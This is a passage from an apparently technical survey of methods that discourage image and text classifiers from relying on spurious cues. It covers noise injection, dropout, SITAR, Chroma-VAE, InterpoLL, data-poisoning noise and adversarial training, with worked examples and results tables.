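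## Noise injected into representations

Random noise can also discourage a classifier from using a feature, by making that feature unreliable during training. *Noise injection* adds new random values each time the classifier processes an example, so a large weight on a noisy feature causes large random errors. Designers can add the noise to the inputs or to the representation. One number in a representation may correspond to a property such as colour, in which case a designer who suspects that colour is a shortcut can add noise to that number.

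### Why noise acts as a penalty

Suppose a linear model multiplies each feature xⱼ by a weight wⱼ and adds the results to get its output f. During training, feature j receives noise a·vⱼ·eⱼ, where eⱼ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The constant a sets the overall strength of the noise, and vⱼ sets how much of it feature j gets. The noise changes the output by a·Σⱼ vⱼwⱼeⱼ, which is zero on average. If the noise on each feature is independent, the expected squared loss is

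(f − y)² + a²·Σⱼ vⱼ²wⱼ²

The second term is an ordinary penalty on the weights. If every vⱼ is 1, it is the L2 penalty with strength a².

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended this result to neural networks. When every input receives noise with a small variance η², the expected squared loss grows by approximately

η²·Σⱼ [(∂f/∂xⱼ)² + (f − y)·∂²f/∂xⱼ²]

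The first part penalises a network whose output changes steeply with its inputs. The second part depends on curvature and can be negative. Bishop showed that the second part averages to almost zero when a flexible network has learned from plenty of data, because the output is then close to the average label for each input. Only the slope penalty then remains. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) describes such noise in the same way. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) proves that, in the model it studies, noise is equivalent to a weighted L2 penalty plus a change in the activation function.

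With cross-entropy loss, the penalty on each slope is proportional to

p(1 − p)·(∂f/∂xⱼ)²

where p is the predicted probability of one of the two classes. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even guess but only 0.01 for a prediction made with 99% confidence. Noise therefore does little to a classifier that is already confident about most examples, as one that follows a strong cue usually is. Spectral decoupling works the other way, since it penalises confidence.

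### Noise that ignores which features are cues

In ColorMNIST, adding the same amount of noise to every feature leaves the classifier relying mainly on colour. Colour, the digit's class and the label are each coded as +1 or −1. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of images and the digit's class in 75%, so their correlations with the label are 0.8 and 0.5. Colour and the digit's class are independent given the label. Least-squares regression gives colour a weight of 0.714 and the digit a weight of 0.214. Adding noise with standard deviation a = 2 to both features shrinks these weights to 0.153 and 0.088. However strong the noise, the weight on colour stays at least 1.6 times the weight on the digit, so the classifier follows colour whenever the two disagree.

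Uniform noise acts as an L2 penalty, so it can also move weight from the signal to a cue that the classifier would otherwise ignore, as L2 did in the earlier two-feature regression.

*Dropout* sets each feature to zero with probability δ and divides the surviving features by 1 − δ, so that each feature's average stays the same. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) showed that in linear regression this amounts to an L2 penalty on features rescaled to the same size. A cue with a large amplitude therefore loses the advantage it has under plain L2. If the cue in the two-feature regression has three times the signal's amplitude, replacing L2 at a strength of 0.1 with the equivalent dropout, a rate of about 9%, lowers the cue's contribution from 0.298 to 0.225. The correct contribution is still zero, however, and increasing the dropout rate to the commonly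 used 50% raises the cue's contribution to 0.28, against 0.37 for the signal.

In logistic regression, dropout penalises a weight only on examples where its feature is present. This favours features that are rare but informative. Wager and colleagues simulated data with 50 useful features, each present in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless features that were always present. On test examples with useful features present, dropout scored 73% and L2 regularisation scored 66%. A rare shortcut would get the same advantage, because the dropout penalty does not depend on the labels or on which features the designer wants the classifier to use.

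Dropout can even favour classifiers that rely on one feature. In *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, Helmbold and Long (2014) proved that the penalty for a single nonzero weight in logistic regression stays below log 2, however large the weight. If two weights grow together, the penalty usually grows without limit. Conflicting examples show why. When both features are present, the cue and the signal push the output in opposite directions and partly cancel. When dropout removes one, the other pushes the output far to one side. A classifier can avoid these swings by giving nearly all its weight to one feature, but the penalty does not ensure that this feature is the signal.

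In *information dropout*, which Achille and Soatto proposed in 2016, the network learns how much noise to apply to each part of the representation. The loss penalises the information the representation carries about the input, so the network adds noise wherever this does not hurt its predictions. This removes details that are irrelevant to the label, but it may not remove a shortcut cue. The cue is relevant to the label in the training data and may take very little information to encode, such as the one bit needed for colour in ColorMNIST.

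An experiment in *Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) suggests that compression does favour such cues. They added a small blue square to 90% of the portraits of blond people in CelebA and trained networks with representations of 4, 32 or 128 numbers. Networks with smaller representations concentrated more on the square. The experiment limited the size of the representation instead of adding noise, but information dropout, which does add noise, did worse than ordinary training in the earlier CIFAR-10 test of PAR.

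### SITAR: more noise for better-correlated features

Noise suppresses a cue only if it affects the cue more than the signal. Pal and colleagues designed SITAR to do this without labels for the cue. They assume that the cue is simpler than the signal and will therefore correlate most strongly with the class label in a suitable representation.

The representation comes from a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a network whose encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, called latent dimensions, and whose decoder rebuilds the image from them. For each dimension, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ, and the decoder receives a value zⱼ drawn at random from the corresponding normal distribution. The loss is the reconstruction error plus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far each dimension's distribution is from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance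 1. A *β-VAE* is a VAE with β raised above 1 to encourage *disentanglement*, in which each dimension controls one property of the image.

SITAR trains the β-VAE and a small classifier together. For each batch of images, it does the following:

- It scores each dimension by the size of its correlation with the label, vⱼ = |corr(μⱼ, y)|.
- It adds noise in proportion to the score, giving z̄ⱼ = zⱼ + a·vⱼ·eⱼ.
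- It updates the networks to reduce the VAE's loss plus ℓ(f(z̄), y) + λ·|f(z̄) − f(z)|².

The first added term is the cross-entropy loss on the noisy representation. The second is a consistency term, which penalises the classifier when the noise changes its output. At test time, the classifier receives the means μ without noise.

For small a, the expected value of the two terms is approximately

ℓ(f(z), y) + a²·Σⱼ vⱼ²·[½·∂²ℓ/∂zⱼ² + λ·|∂f/∂zⱼ|²]

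The term with ½ penalises curvature in the loss, and the term with λ penalises the classifier's slope, or Jacobian. Both penalties are largest along the dimensions that correlate best with the label. The proof in the first version of the paper drops part of the curvature term by treating the average change in the output as zero, which holds only if the classifier is linear around z. Bishop's argument justifies dropping that part near the end of training, when errors average out. The consistency term doesn't require this argument, and it lacks the factor p(1 − p), so it penalises slopes even where the classifier is confident.

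### Testing the assumption on two features

The squared-loss formula shows how well this kind of noise works in the ColorMNIST example, where the correlations with the label are 0.8 for the cue and 0.5 for the signal. In the table, a feature's contribution is the average amount it moves the output towards the right label, calculated as its weight times its correlation. The last two columns give accuracy when the cue's correlation reverses to −0.8, one for features that take only the values +1 and −1, and the other for features that are normally distributed within each class.

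| Noise strength a | Weights (cue, signal) | Contributions (cue, signal) | Reversed cue, two-valued features | Reversed cue, normal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.714, 0.214 | 0.571, 0.107 | 10% | 16% |
| 1 | 0.423, 0.265 | 0.339, 0.132 | 10% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.201, 0.210 | 0.161, 0.105 | 75% | 40% |
| Unlimited | Ratio 1 to 1.6 | Equal | 75% | 50% |

With two-valued features, the classifier's prediction depends only on the feature with the larger weight. The signal's weight overtakes the cue's when a reaches about 1.87, and colour then has no effect on the prediction. With normally distributed features, even unlimited noise only makes the two contributions equal. When the cue reverses, they cancel and accuracy is at chance, although the signal alone would give 72%.

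The same noise harms a good classifier if the signal has a higher correlation with the label than the cue does. Swapping the two correlations swaps the weights on the signal and the cue. Without noise, the classifier then relies mainly on the signal and, with two-valued features, is right 90% of the time regardless of the cue. With a = 2, it follows the cue, and its accuracy falls to 75% on data like the training set and 25% when the cue reverses.

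The signal has more influence when it is spread over several dimensions, because all dimensions that correlate with the label approach an equal contribution as the noise grows. Suppose four dimensions, each with a correlation of 0.277, together predict the label as well as the single signal did. With a = 2, their combined contribution is slightly larger than the cue's. With unlimited noise, it is four times as large, and accuracy with a reversed cue and normal features rises from 50% to 67%. However, a complex cue, such as a photograph's background, may also occupy many dimensions and gain influence in the same way.

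The encoder might also reduce the effect of the noise by enlarging the cue. Tripling the cue's values changes neither its correlations nor the amount of noise, and it lets the classifier use a third of the weight. The penalty on the cue then falls to a ninth. With a = 2, this raises the cue's contribution from 0.16 to 0.46. The KL term discourages this. With β = 2, raising a dimension's variance from 1 to 9 adds 8 to the average loss, far more than the 0.69 cross-entropy loss of a two-class classifier that always guesses.

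### Results on ColorMNIST

Pal and colleagues first checked their assumption by training a β-VAE on ColorMNIST without labels. One latent dimension had a correlation of about 0.72 with the label, the highest of any dimension. Changing its value changed the colour of the reconstructed digit but hardly affected its shape.

The table gives results from the first version of the paper, for training images in which colour matches the label 90% of the time. Ordinary training did worse in that version than in the revised one, where it scored 27.3% out of distribution.

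| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.7% | 10.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Chroma-VAE | 72.5% | 72.4% |
| SITAR | 71.8% | 72.5% |

SITAR comes close to the 75% that a perfect digit classifier would score. Its advantage is greatest when colour matches the label in every training image. In that case it scored 70.3% out of distribution, while ordinary training, Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure all scored 0%. The last two methods give extra weight to examples that a cue-following model finds difficult, and this training set has none. SITAR can still succeed because it relies on an assumption about correlation rather than on examples where colour and label conflict.

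The assumption was wrong when the images contained no colour cue, because the best-correlated dimensions then describe the digit and the noise is added to the signal. In that case, SITAR scored 68.8% in distribution, compared with 74.4% for ordinary training. A designer who doesn't know whether there is a cue to suppress would therefore risk losing almost six points by using it.

Adding the same amount of noise to every dimension left out-of-distribution accuracy near that of ordinary training, which agrees with the calculation for uniform noise. Targeted noise raised accuracy to about 70%, but it failed without the consistency term. With a = 1, the cue remains informative, although Pal and colleagues argue that noise makes it uninformative. If the encoder places the two colours at +1 and −1, the colour can still be read correctly 92% of the time after adding noise with a standard deviation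 of 0.72. The noisy colour then matches the label in 83% of images, so it predicts the label better than the digit does.

The consistency term makes up for this by strengthening the penalty. In the squared-loss example, it multiplies the penalty by 1 + λ. With a = 1, the classifier follows the cue when λ = 0 and the signal when λ = 10, the value used on ColorMNIST.

### Photographs, tissue slides and the choice of settings

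For CelebA and Waterbirds, Pal and colleagues removed every conflicting example from the training and validation sets, so in the first CelebA task all the blond people were women and all the others were men. In a second CelebA task, the label was whether a person looked attractive, and the cue was whether they were smiling. The networks learned from small images without pretraining. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

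| Method | CelebA, hair colour | CelebA, attractiveness | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.5% | 15.3% | 23.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 26.3% | 20.9% | 18.8% |
| Chroma-VAE | 54.4% | 53.1% | 11.2% |
| SITAR | 58.9% | 61.0% | 31.0% |

SITAR had the best score on each task, but its 31.0% on Waterbirds is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Its average accuracy there was 57.1%, while a classifier that always predicted "landbird" would score 78% on the same test set. The comparison with Chroma-VAE on CelebA is also less direct than it looks, because the Chroma-VAE scores probably come from an earlier paper and not from a new experiment. They are identical to those that Yang and colleagues had published, and their reported spread is zero.

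In a later experiment on Waterbirds, SITAR reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.3% when applied to features from a pretrained ResNet-50. The training data included conflicting examples, and the researchers selected the model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires cue labels. The result shows that SITAR can work with a strong encoder, but not that it can find the signal in Waterbirds without such help.

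On Camelyon17, SITAR scored 83.3% at the new hospitals, compared with 81.6% for ordinary training. SITAR's standard deviation over three runs was 2.1 points, larger than the 1.7-point difference.

The settings varied widely between datasets. The last column below gives the maximum weight of the consistency penalty on a dimension's slope, reached when the dimension correlates perfectly with the label.

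| Dataset | Noise strength a | Consistency weight λ | λ·a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.5 |
| CelebA | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Waterbirds | 0.01 | 10 | 0.001 |

The penalty on Waterbirds was 10,000 times weaker than on ColorMNIST. It may have contributed little to SITAR's seven-point gain over ordinary training, since SITAR also adds a VAE. A test of the same VAE without noise would settle the question, but the Waterbirds comparison does not include one.

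Pal and colleagues report that they chose the settings by class-averaged accuracy on validation data from the training distribution. That rule would not have led them to SITAR's settings on ColorMNIST, where ordinary training was 18 points more accurate than SITAR on such data. On the other datasets, a classifier that followed the cue could get a perfect validation score. A designer who knows only the training distribution therefore has no reliable way to set the noise strength, even though the method needs no labels for the cue.

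### Chroma-VAE: giving the cue its own part of the representation

Chroma-VAE also uses a VAE, but it is meant to separate the cue from the rest of the representation instead of disturbing it. Yang and colleagues divide the latent dimensions into two parts, z₁ and z₂. The decoder uses both parts to rebuild the image, while a first classifier uses only z₁. Training with the label therefore pushes the most easily encoded predictive information into z₁, and z₂ holds the other information needed to rebuild the image. Yang and colleagues then freeze the encoder, discard the first classifier and train a new one on z₂.

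On ColorMNIST, the classifier on z₁ scored 89.0% in distribution and 14.5% out of distribution, much like ordinary training. The classifier on z₂ scored 72.5% and 72.4%. A VAE with an undivided representation did not help, scoring 13.2% out of distribution, so having to reconstruct the whole image evidently does not stop a classifier from using only the cue.

Yang and colleagues also tested the method on hair colour in CelebA with the blue square as a cue.

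| Test images | Ordinary training | Chroma-VAE | Classifier without access to the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square on all blond people | 99.8% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| No squares | 90.9% | 91.8% | 94.6% |
| Square on everyone else | 4.5% | 87.2% | 92.1% |

The remaining gap of about five points in the last row suggests that z₁ absorbed some useful features along with the square. If z₁ is too large, it absorbs so much of the signal that z₂ has little left to use. Yang and colleagues suggest choosing its size by reconstructing images from each part and checking by eye where the cue appears, which works only if someone knows what to look for.

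The method suits compact cues that almost always match the label. Backgrounds like those in Waterbirds contain much more information, and Yang and colleagues warned that they might not fit into a small z₁. The 11.2% that Pal and colleagues measured on Waterbirds supports this. On chest X-rays from two collections with different rates of pneumonia, worst-group accuracy rose from 10.3% to 57.8%, but average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%. The VAE could not reproduce X-rays well enough to preserve all the signs of disease.

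Pal and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The best ColorMNIST result came from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the most common label among the training images closest to it in z₂. When they replaced this classifier with logistic regression or a small neural network, most of the robustness disappeared. They explain that z₂ still contains the cue, only on a smaller scale. Shrinking the cue to a tenth of its size reduces its effect on squared distances to a hundredth, so it has little effect on a nearest-neighbour classifier, but a linear classifier can compensate with a weight ten times as large.

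### The limits of disentanglement

SITAR depends on the cue having its own dimension. When Pal and colleagues reduced β towards zero, out-of-distribution accuracy on ColorMNIST fell to about 10%, the same as with ordinary training. They attribute the drop to entanglement, in which one dimension mixes several properties. A low β also removes the penalty for enlarging the cue, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

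The two-feature example shows that entanglement alone can be enough. Suppose the encoder outputs the sum and the difference of the cue and the signal, each scaled to a variance of 1. The sum correlates with the label at 0.777 and the difference at 0.274, so most of the noise goes to the sum. With a = 2, the resulting classifier gives the cue a weight of 0.328 and the signal a weight of −0.056, so it relies on the cue and counts the signal as evidence for the wrong label. When the cue and the signal had separate dimensions, the same noise gave them nearly equal weights.

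A VAE may well learn such a mixture of the cue and the signal. Its KL term compares the latent values with a normal distribution that is unchanged by rotation, so matching that distribution does not determine which properties get their own dimensions. Encouraging independent dimensions can even favour the mixture, because the sum and difference of the cue and the signal are uncorrelated. The cue and the signal themselves have a correlation of 0.4, since both correlate with the label.

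Yang and colleagues say this correlation is why raising β hurt Chroma-VAE on ColorMNIST. Out-of-distribution accuracy fell from 72.4% at β = 1 to 62.8% at β = 10 and 49.4% at β = 100. However, in-distribution accuracy fell just as far, to 63.1% and 50.6%. If colour had leaked into z₂, the classifier should have done better in distribution than out of it. More likely, the strong KL term erased the details needed to recognise the digits.

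When the cue is labelled, the encoder can be trained directly to separate it from the class. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared methods that train one part of the representation to predict the diagnosis and another to predict the cue, with a penalty on statistical dependence between the parts. In chest X-rays, for example, the diagnosis was fluid around the lungs and the cue was the patient's sex. The methods improved classification when the diagnosis and the cue were strongly correlated in the training data. The best models were also trained on data in which rare combinations of diagnosis and cue were oversampled. This makes sense because the two parts cannot be both accurate and independent while the diagnosis and the cue are correlated, and oversampling weakens the correlation.

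One penalty that Müller and Berens tested, the maximum mean discrepancy between the two parts, is zero whenever their distributions match. Two identical copies would therefore incur no penalty, although each would reveal everything about the other. Their distance-correlation penalty avoids this flaw because it is zero only when the parts are independent.

### InterpoLL: moving examples towards conflicting ones

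Conflicting examples can show which direction in a representation corresponds to the cue, without a separate dimension for it. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, use them to alter the representations of the other training examples. Their method, InterpoLL, first trains a small language model in the ordinary way and treats the examples it gets wrong as conflicting. During the main training, it pairs each of the remaining examples i with a random conflicting example j that has the same label, and replaces the representation of i with

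(1 − λ)·h(xᵢ) + λ·h(xⱼ)

Here h is the encoder and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. Conflicting examples keep their original representations.

When two paired examples have the same signal but opposite cues, interpolation leaves the signal unchanged and multiplies the cue by 1 − 2λ, which averages ½. In the earlier logistic regression, this reduces the ratio of the cue's first gradient to the signal's from 2.4 to 1.05. Because λ stays below 0.5, the cue keeps its sign and a classifier can still use it, so the method weakens the gradient on the cue without removing it.

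Korakakis and colleagues tested InterpoLL with BERT on MultiNLI (MNLI), with HANS as its conflicting test set. They also used FEVER, a fact-checking dataset; QQP, which contains pairs of questions that may mean the same thing; and FDCL18, which contains abusive and harmless tweets.

| Dataset | Average or in-distribution accuracy, ordinary → InterpoLL | Accuracy on conflicting examples, ordinary → InterpoLL |
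|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.9% → 84.6% | 62.4% → 75.6% |
| FEVER | 88.4% → 87.8% | 55.9% → 68.7% |
| QQP | 90.2% → 89.8% | 33.8% → 56.9% |
| FDCL18 | 81.3% → 78.8% | 35.6% → 61.2% |
| CivilComments | 85.2% → 84.7% | 63.5% → 73.9% |

The gains are large, and the losses are small except on FDCL18. The gains also persist in larger models. T5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, improved from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS. Training on MNLI took five hours, compared with four for ordinary training.

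InterpoLL's accuracy depends on which examples it pairs. Mixup, an older method that interpolates random pairs of examples and their labels, scored 69.3% on HANS, about six points below InterpoLL. InterpoLL also did worse when it paired examples with different labels, or when it moved the conflicting examples towards the others. Allowing λ to exceed 0.5 sharply reduced accuracy.

Most of the cue information stays in the representation, as the calculation suggests. Korakakis and colleagues measured how easily a probe could extract three cues, including word overlap and negation. On their scale, where higher numbers mean easier extraction, overlap scored 2.9 after ordinary training and 2.7 after InterpoLL, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. They conclude that InterpoLL reduces the cue in the representation, but differences this small are weak evidence. InterpoLL's improvement on HANS is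 much clearer.

Korakakis and colleagues found that InterpoLL tolerated wrong labels better than ordinary training did. With 5% of the training labels wrong, InterpoLL scored 64.8% on MNLI and ordinary training scored 41.8%. This is unexpected, because the small model will often misclassify a mislabelled example and InterpoLL will then treat it as conflicting, which should make InterpoLL vulnerable to wrong labels. The comparison may reflect some other problem in training, since ordinary training's score fell from 84.9%, far more than so few wrong labels would normally cause.

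The small model found about 95% of the known conflicting examples in MNLI, but this figure does not measure how many of the examples it selected were merely difficult. Such examples may weaken useful features as well as the cue. If the cue always matches the label, as in the versions of CelebA and Waterbirds without conflicting examples, InterpoLL has no suitable examples to interpolate towards.

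## Noise and adversarial perturbation of inputs

A regulariser can alter the input instead of the representation, either with random noise or with changes chosen to make an example harder to classify. The changes have to leave the object recognisable, so they can only disrupt cues that are small in some sense. Many cues may be small enough, since Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that patterns too faint for people to notice can predict an image's class.

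"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) describes an experiment that began with a network trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. For each training image, the researchers picked a class at random and changed the pixels slightly until the network assigned the image to that class. They then relabelled the image to match, so a picture that still looked like a dog might carry the label "ship". A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. The visible objects had almost no relation to the new labels, so the network must have learned mainly from the faint changes. In a second version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label. A network that relied on the visible objects would then have misclassified the test photographs, but the new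 network still scored 43.7%.

Ilyas and colleagues call a feature f *useful* if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is *robustly useful* if the average stays positive after someone changes each input in the most damaging way allowed:

E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

Here δ is the change, and a limit on its size defines what is allowed. The faint patterns are useful but not robustly useful.

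Whether the predictive patterns that adversarial attacks exploit count as cues depends on what the designer wants. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes patterns that are entangled with visible features of the object from patterns that are artefacts of the dataset. Only the artefacts are clearly cues. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit a predictive pattern from those that only exploit a weakness in one network's weights.

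### Poisoning noise as a planted shortcut

People who want to stop others from training on their photographs can add slight noise to the images before publishing them, which is a form of data poisoning. The noise contains faint cues, and a network trained on these images does badly on clean photographs.

*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined the noise from four such methods. A linear classifier given only the noise predicted the images' labels with a training accuracy of at least 91.5%, compared with 49.9% for one given the clean CIFAR-10 images. The noise was therefore a much simpler feature than the objects in the images.

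To test whether simplicity was enough, Yu and colleagues made noise without a neural network. They drew random points in clusters, one per class, turned each number into a square patch of pixels, and scaled the result so that a typical pixel changed by about 2% of the brightness range. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with this noise added lowered its accuracy on clean test images from 94.7% to 13.5%. Generating the noise took less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for two of the earlier methods. A classifier can evidently learn a very faint cue in preference to the image content if the cue is simple enough and always matches the label.

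The noise did little harm to what the network learned from clean images. When 80% of the training images were poisoned, test accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 86.5% when the network was trained on only the clean 20%.

However, the cue need not be linearly separable. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) found that a linear classifier reached only 39.6% training accuracy with one effective kind of noise, generated by an autoregressive process. Linear noise is still an easy way to poison data, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) constructs its poisoned data using only linear classifiers.

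### Adversarial training

*Adversarial training* replaces each training input with the most damaging version within a limit ε:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ denotes the network's weights. In practice, an algorithm approximates the maximum by changing the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss, in one step or several. An ℓ∞ limit keeps every pixel change within ε. An ℓ2 limit applies to the square root of the sum of squared changes, and an ℓ1 limit to the sum of absolute changes.

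Adversarial perturbation of inputs shares little with an adversarial discriminator except the name. It needs no second network and no labels for the shortcut cue, and it perturbs whichever features the classifier currently uses, including the intended signal.

Adversarial training works well against much poisoning noise, which is small by design. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) reports success against six kinds of noise and gives a theoretical justification. Newer noise is harder to counter. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), adversarial training on poisoned images reached only 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points below training on the originals. Part of that gap may come from adversarial training itself, which usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

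A cue can also be a large change to a tiny area of the image. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes a one-pixel shortcut that sets selected pixels to extreme values. A perturbation with an ℓ∞ limit of a few per cent cannot hide a pixel that has changed from black to white.

### Two features of different scale

The earlier logistic regression shows what adversarial training does when the cue is larger than the signal. The cue had amplitude 3 and was right in 90% of examples, while the signal had amplitude 1 and was always right. Suppose an ℓ∞ attack can shift each feature by up to ε. If the classifier gives a feature a positive weight, the attack shifts that feature against the label. For a feature with amplitude A that is right with probability p, the average of y·x falls from A(2p − 1) to

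A(2p − 1) − ε

The table gives this value for the original example and for one with the amplitudes swapped.

| ε | Large cue | Small signal | Small cue | Large signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 1.8 |

When the value is negative, any weight on the feature raises the worst-case loss, so training drops the feature. An attack of 1.2 removes the cue, as the designer hoped, when the cue is small and the signal is large, but it removes the signal when the cue is large and the signal is small. In the second case, the classifier follows the cue and has 90% accuracy in distribution, but 10% if the cue reverses. Ordinary training would eventually have learned the signal in this example.

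A weaker attack also favours the large cue. At ε = 0.5, the cue's initial advantage over the signal grows from 2.4 to 3.8.

The norm used to limit the attack also matters. For a linear model, the largest change an attack can make to the output is ε times the sum of the absolute weights under an ℓ∞ limit, and ε times the square root of the sum of squared weights under an ℓ2 limit. Training against an ℓ2 attack therefore favours splitting weight between the signal and a near-duplicate cue, as an L2 penalty does. Splitting a weight of 1 evenly between the two reduces the largest change from ε to 0.71ε under an ℓ2 limit, because the attack has to divide its perturbation between two inputs, but leaves it at ε under an ℓ∞ limit.

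### Evidence that adversarial training can increase reliance on cues

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi analysed this effect in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022). In their linear regression, the inputs follow a normal distribution and fall into core features, which determine the label apart from some random noise, and spurious features, which only correlate with the core ones. These correspond to the signal and the cue. They prove that the adversarial loss equals

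(1 − 2/π)·σ² + (√(2/π)·σ + ε·‖θ‖)²

where σ² is the model's ordinary mean squared error and ‖θ‖ measures the size of its weights. For an ℓ∞ attack, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the absolute weights. For an ℓ2 attack it is the square root of the sum of squares, and for an ℓ1 attack it is the largest absolute weight.

The loss rises with both the error and the size of the weights, so the best model has the lowest error possible for weights of its size. An ordinary weight penalty of some strength would therefore select the same model. The penalty is L1 for an ℓ∞ attack and L2 for an ℓ2 attack. The earlier results for penalties also apply here, including L2's tendency to move weight to the cue. With one signal and one cue, an ℓ∞ attack moves weight to the cue only if their correlation, multiplied by the cue's scale relative to the signal's, exceeds 1. With a correlation of 0.9, the cue has to be more than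 about 1.11 times as large as the signal.

Moayeri and colleagues evaluated their formula for two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits, stronger attacks made the model rely more on the spurious features. Under an ℓ∞ limit, this happened only after they enlarged the spurious features. They state this need for larger spurious features as a general condition, but in the earlier example, L1 gave some weight to a cue that partly duplicated two concepts, although it was no larger than either.

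The image experiments used 20 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, ten with an ℓ2 limit on the perturbation and ten with an ℓ∞ limit. They measured how much accuracy on ImageNet-9 fell when the new background came from a random image instead of another image of the same class. The drop was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. For the ResNet-50 trained against the strongest ℓ2 attack, a random background removed 18.9% of the accuracy, compared with 9.7% after ordinary training.

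On Waterbirds, they froze each network and trained a new final layer. The gap between images with the usual background and those with the opposite one grew for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks. The evidence is strong for ℓ2 but weak for ℓ∞, where half or slightly more of the networks got worse. It is also unclear whether the networks had learned more about backgrounds or less about birds, since adversarial training may have removed fine details of plumage, which would also widen the gap.

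Another comparison used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects taken in people's homes from unusual angles. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on it than ordinary networks did. On ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and similar corruptions to ImageNet photographs, all the networks kept about the same share. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to background cues, which ImageNet-C leaves in place. ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, so backgrounds may explain only part of the difference.

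A cue can even make a classifier more resistant to attack. When CIFAR-10 images were tinted so that colour helped to predict the class, networks trained on them were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. Resistance to attack therefore doesn't show that a classifier has stopped using a cue.

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) identify conditions in which adversarial perturbations help. They studied a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature, varying how often the spurious feature matched the label and how separable each feature was, meaning how far apart its two classes lay relative to their spread. Small ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy on balanced test data when the spurious correlation was moderate, but when it was strong, they helped only if the core feature was more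 separable than the spurious one. The experiments used only synthetic data. Predicting whether adversarial training will help requires knowing the features' separability, which the researchers acknowledge is hard to measure in real images.

### Random and learned noise

Random noise takes less compute than adversarial perturbation because it requires no search for the worst change to each image. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise added to half of the images. The best standard deviation was about 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

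They also trained a small network to generate the noise that most confused the classifier, while the classifier learned to resist it. One version drew the noise for each pixel independently, and another allowed correlations within 3-by-3 blocks, which made the noise resemble snow. To stop the classifier from losing its resistance to earlier kinds of noise, they kept earlier generators and mixed their output into the training images.

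| Training | Clean images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without its noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise, independent pixels | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Learned noise, 3×3 blocks | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| Learned noise, 3×3 blocks, with repainted images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |
| Adversarial training | 60.5% | 29.1% | 32.0% |

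The last column is the fairer test, since training on noise naturally helps with noisy test images. Training with Gaussian noise still raised accuracy there by almost five points, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Learning the noise added less than a point. Adversarial training did much worse than ordinary training, mostly because it was less accurate on clean images. It kept 48% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 52% for ordinary training, which fits the finding of Moayeri and colleagues that this share hardly changes.

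These gains do not show that noise protects against changed backgrounds or reversed cues, because Rusak and colleagues tested neither. Blurring a photograph of a cow on grass, for example, leaves the grass available as a cue. Li, Gai and Zhang found that noise in the images increased the bias towards colour on ColorMNIST, where the cue does reverse.

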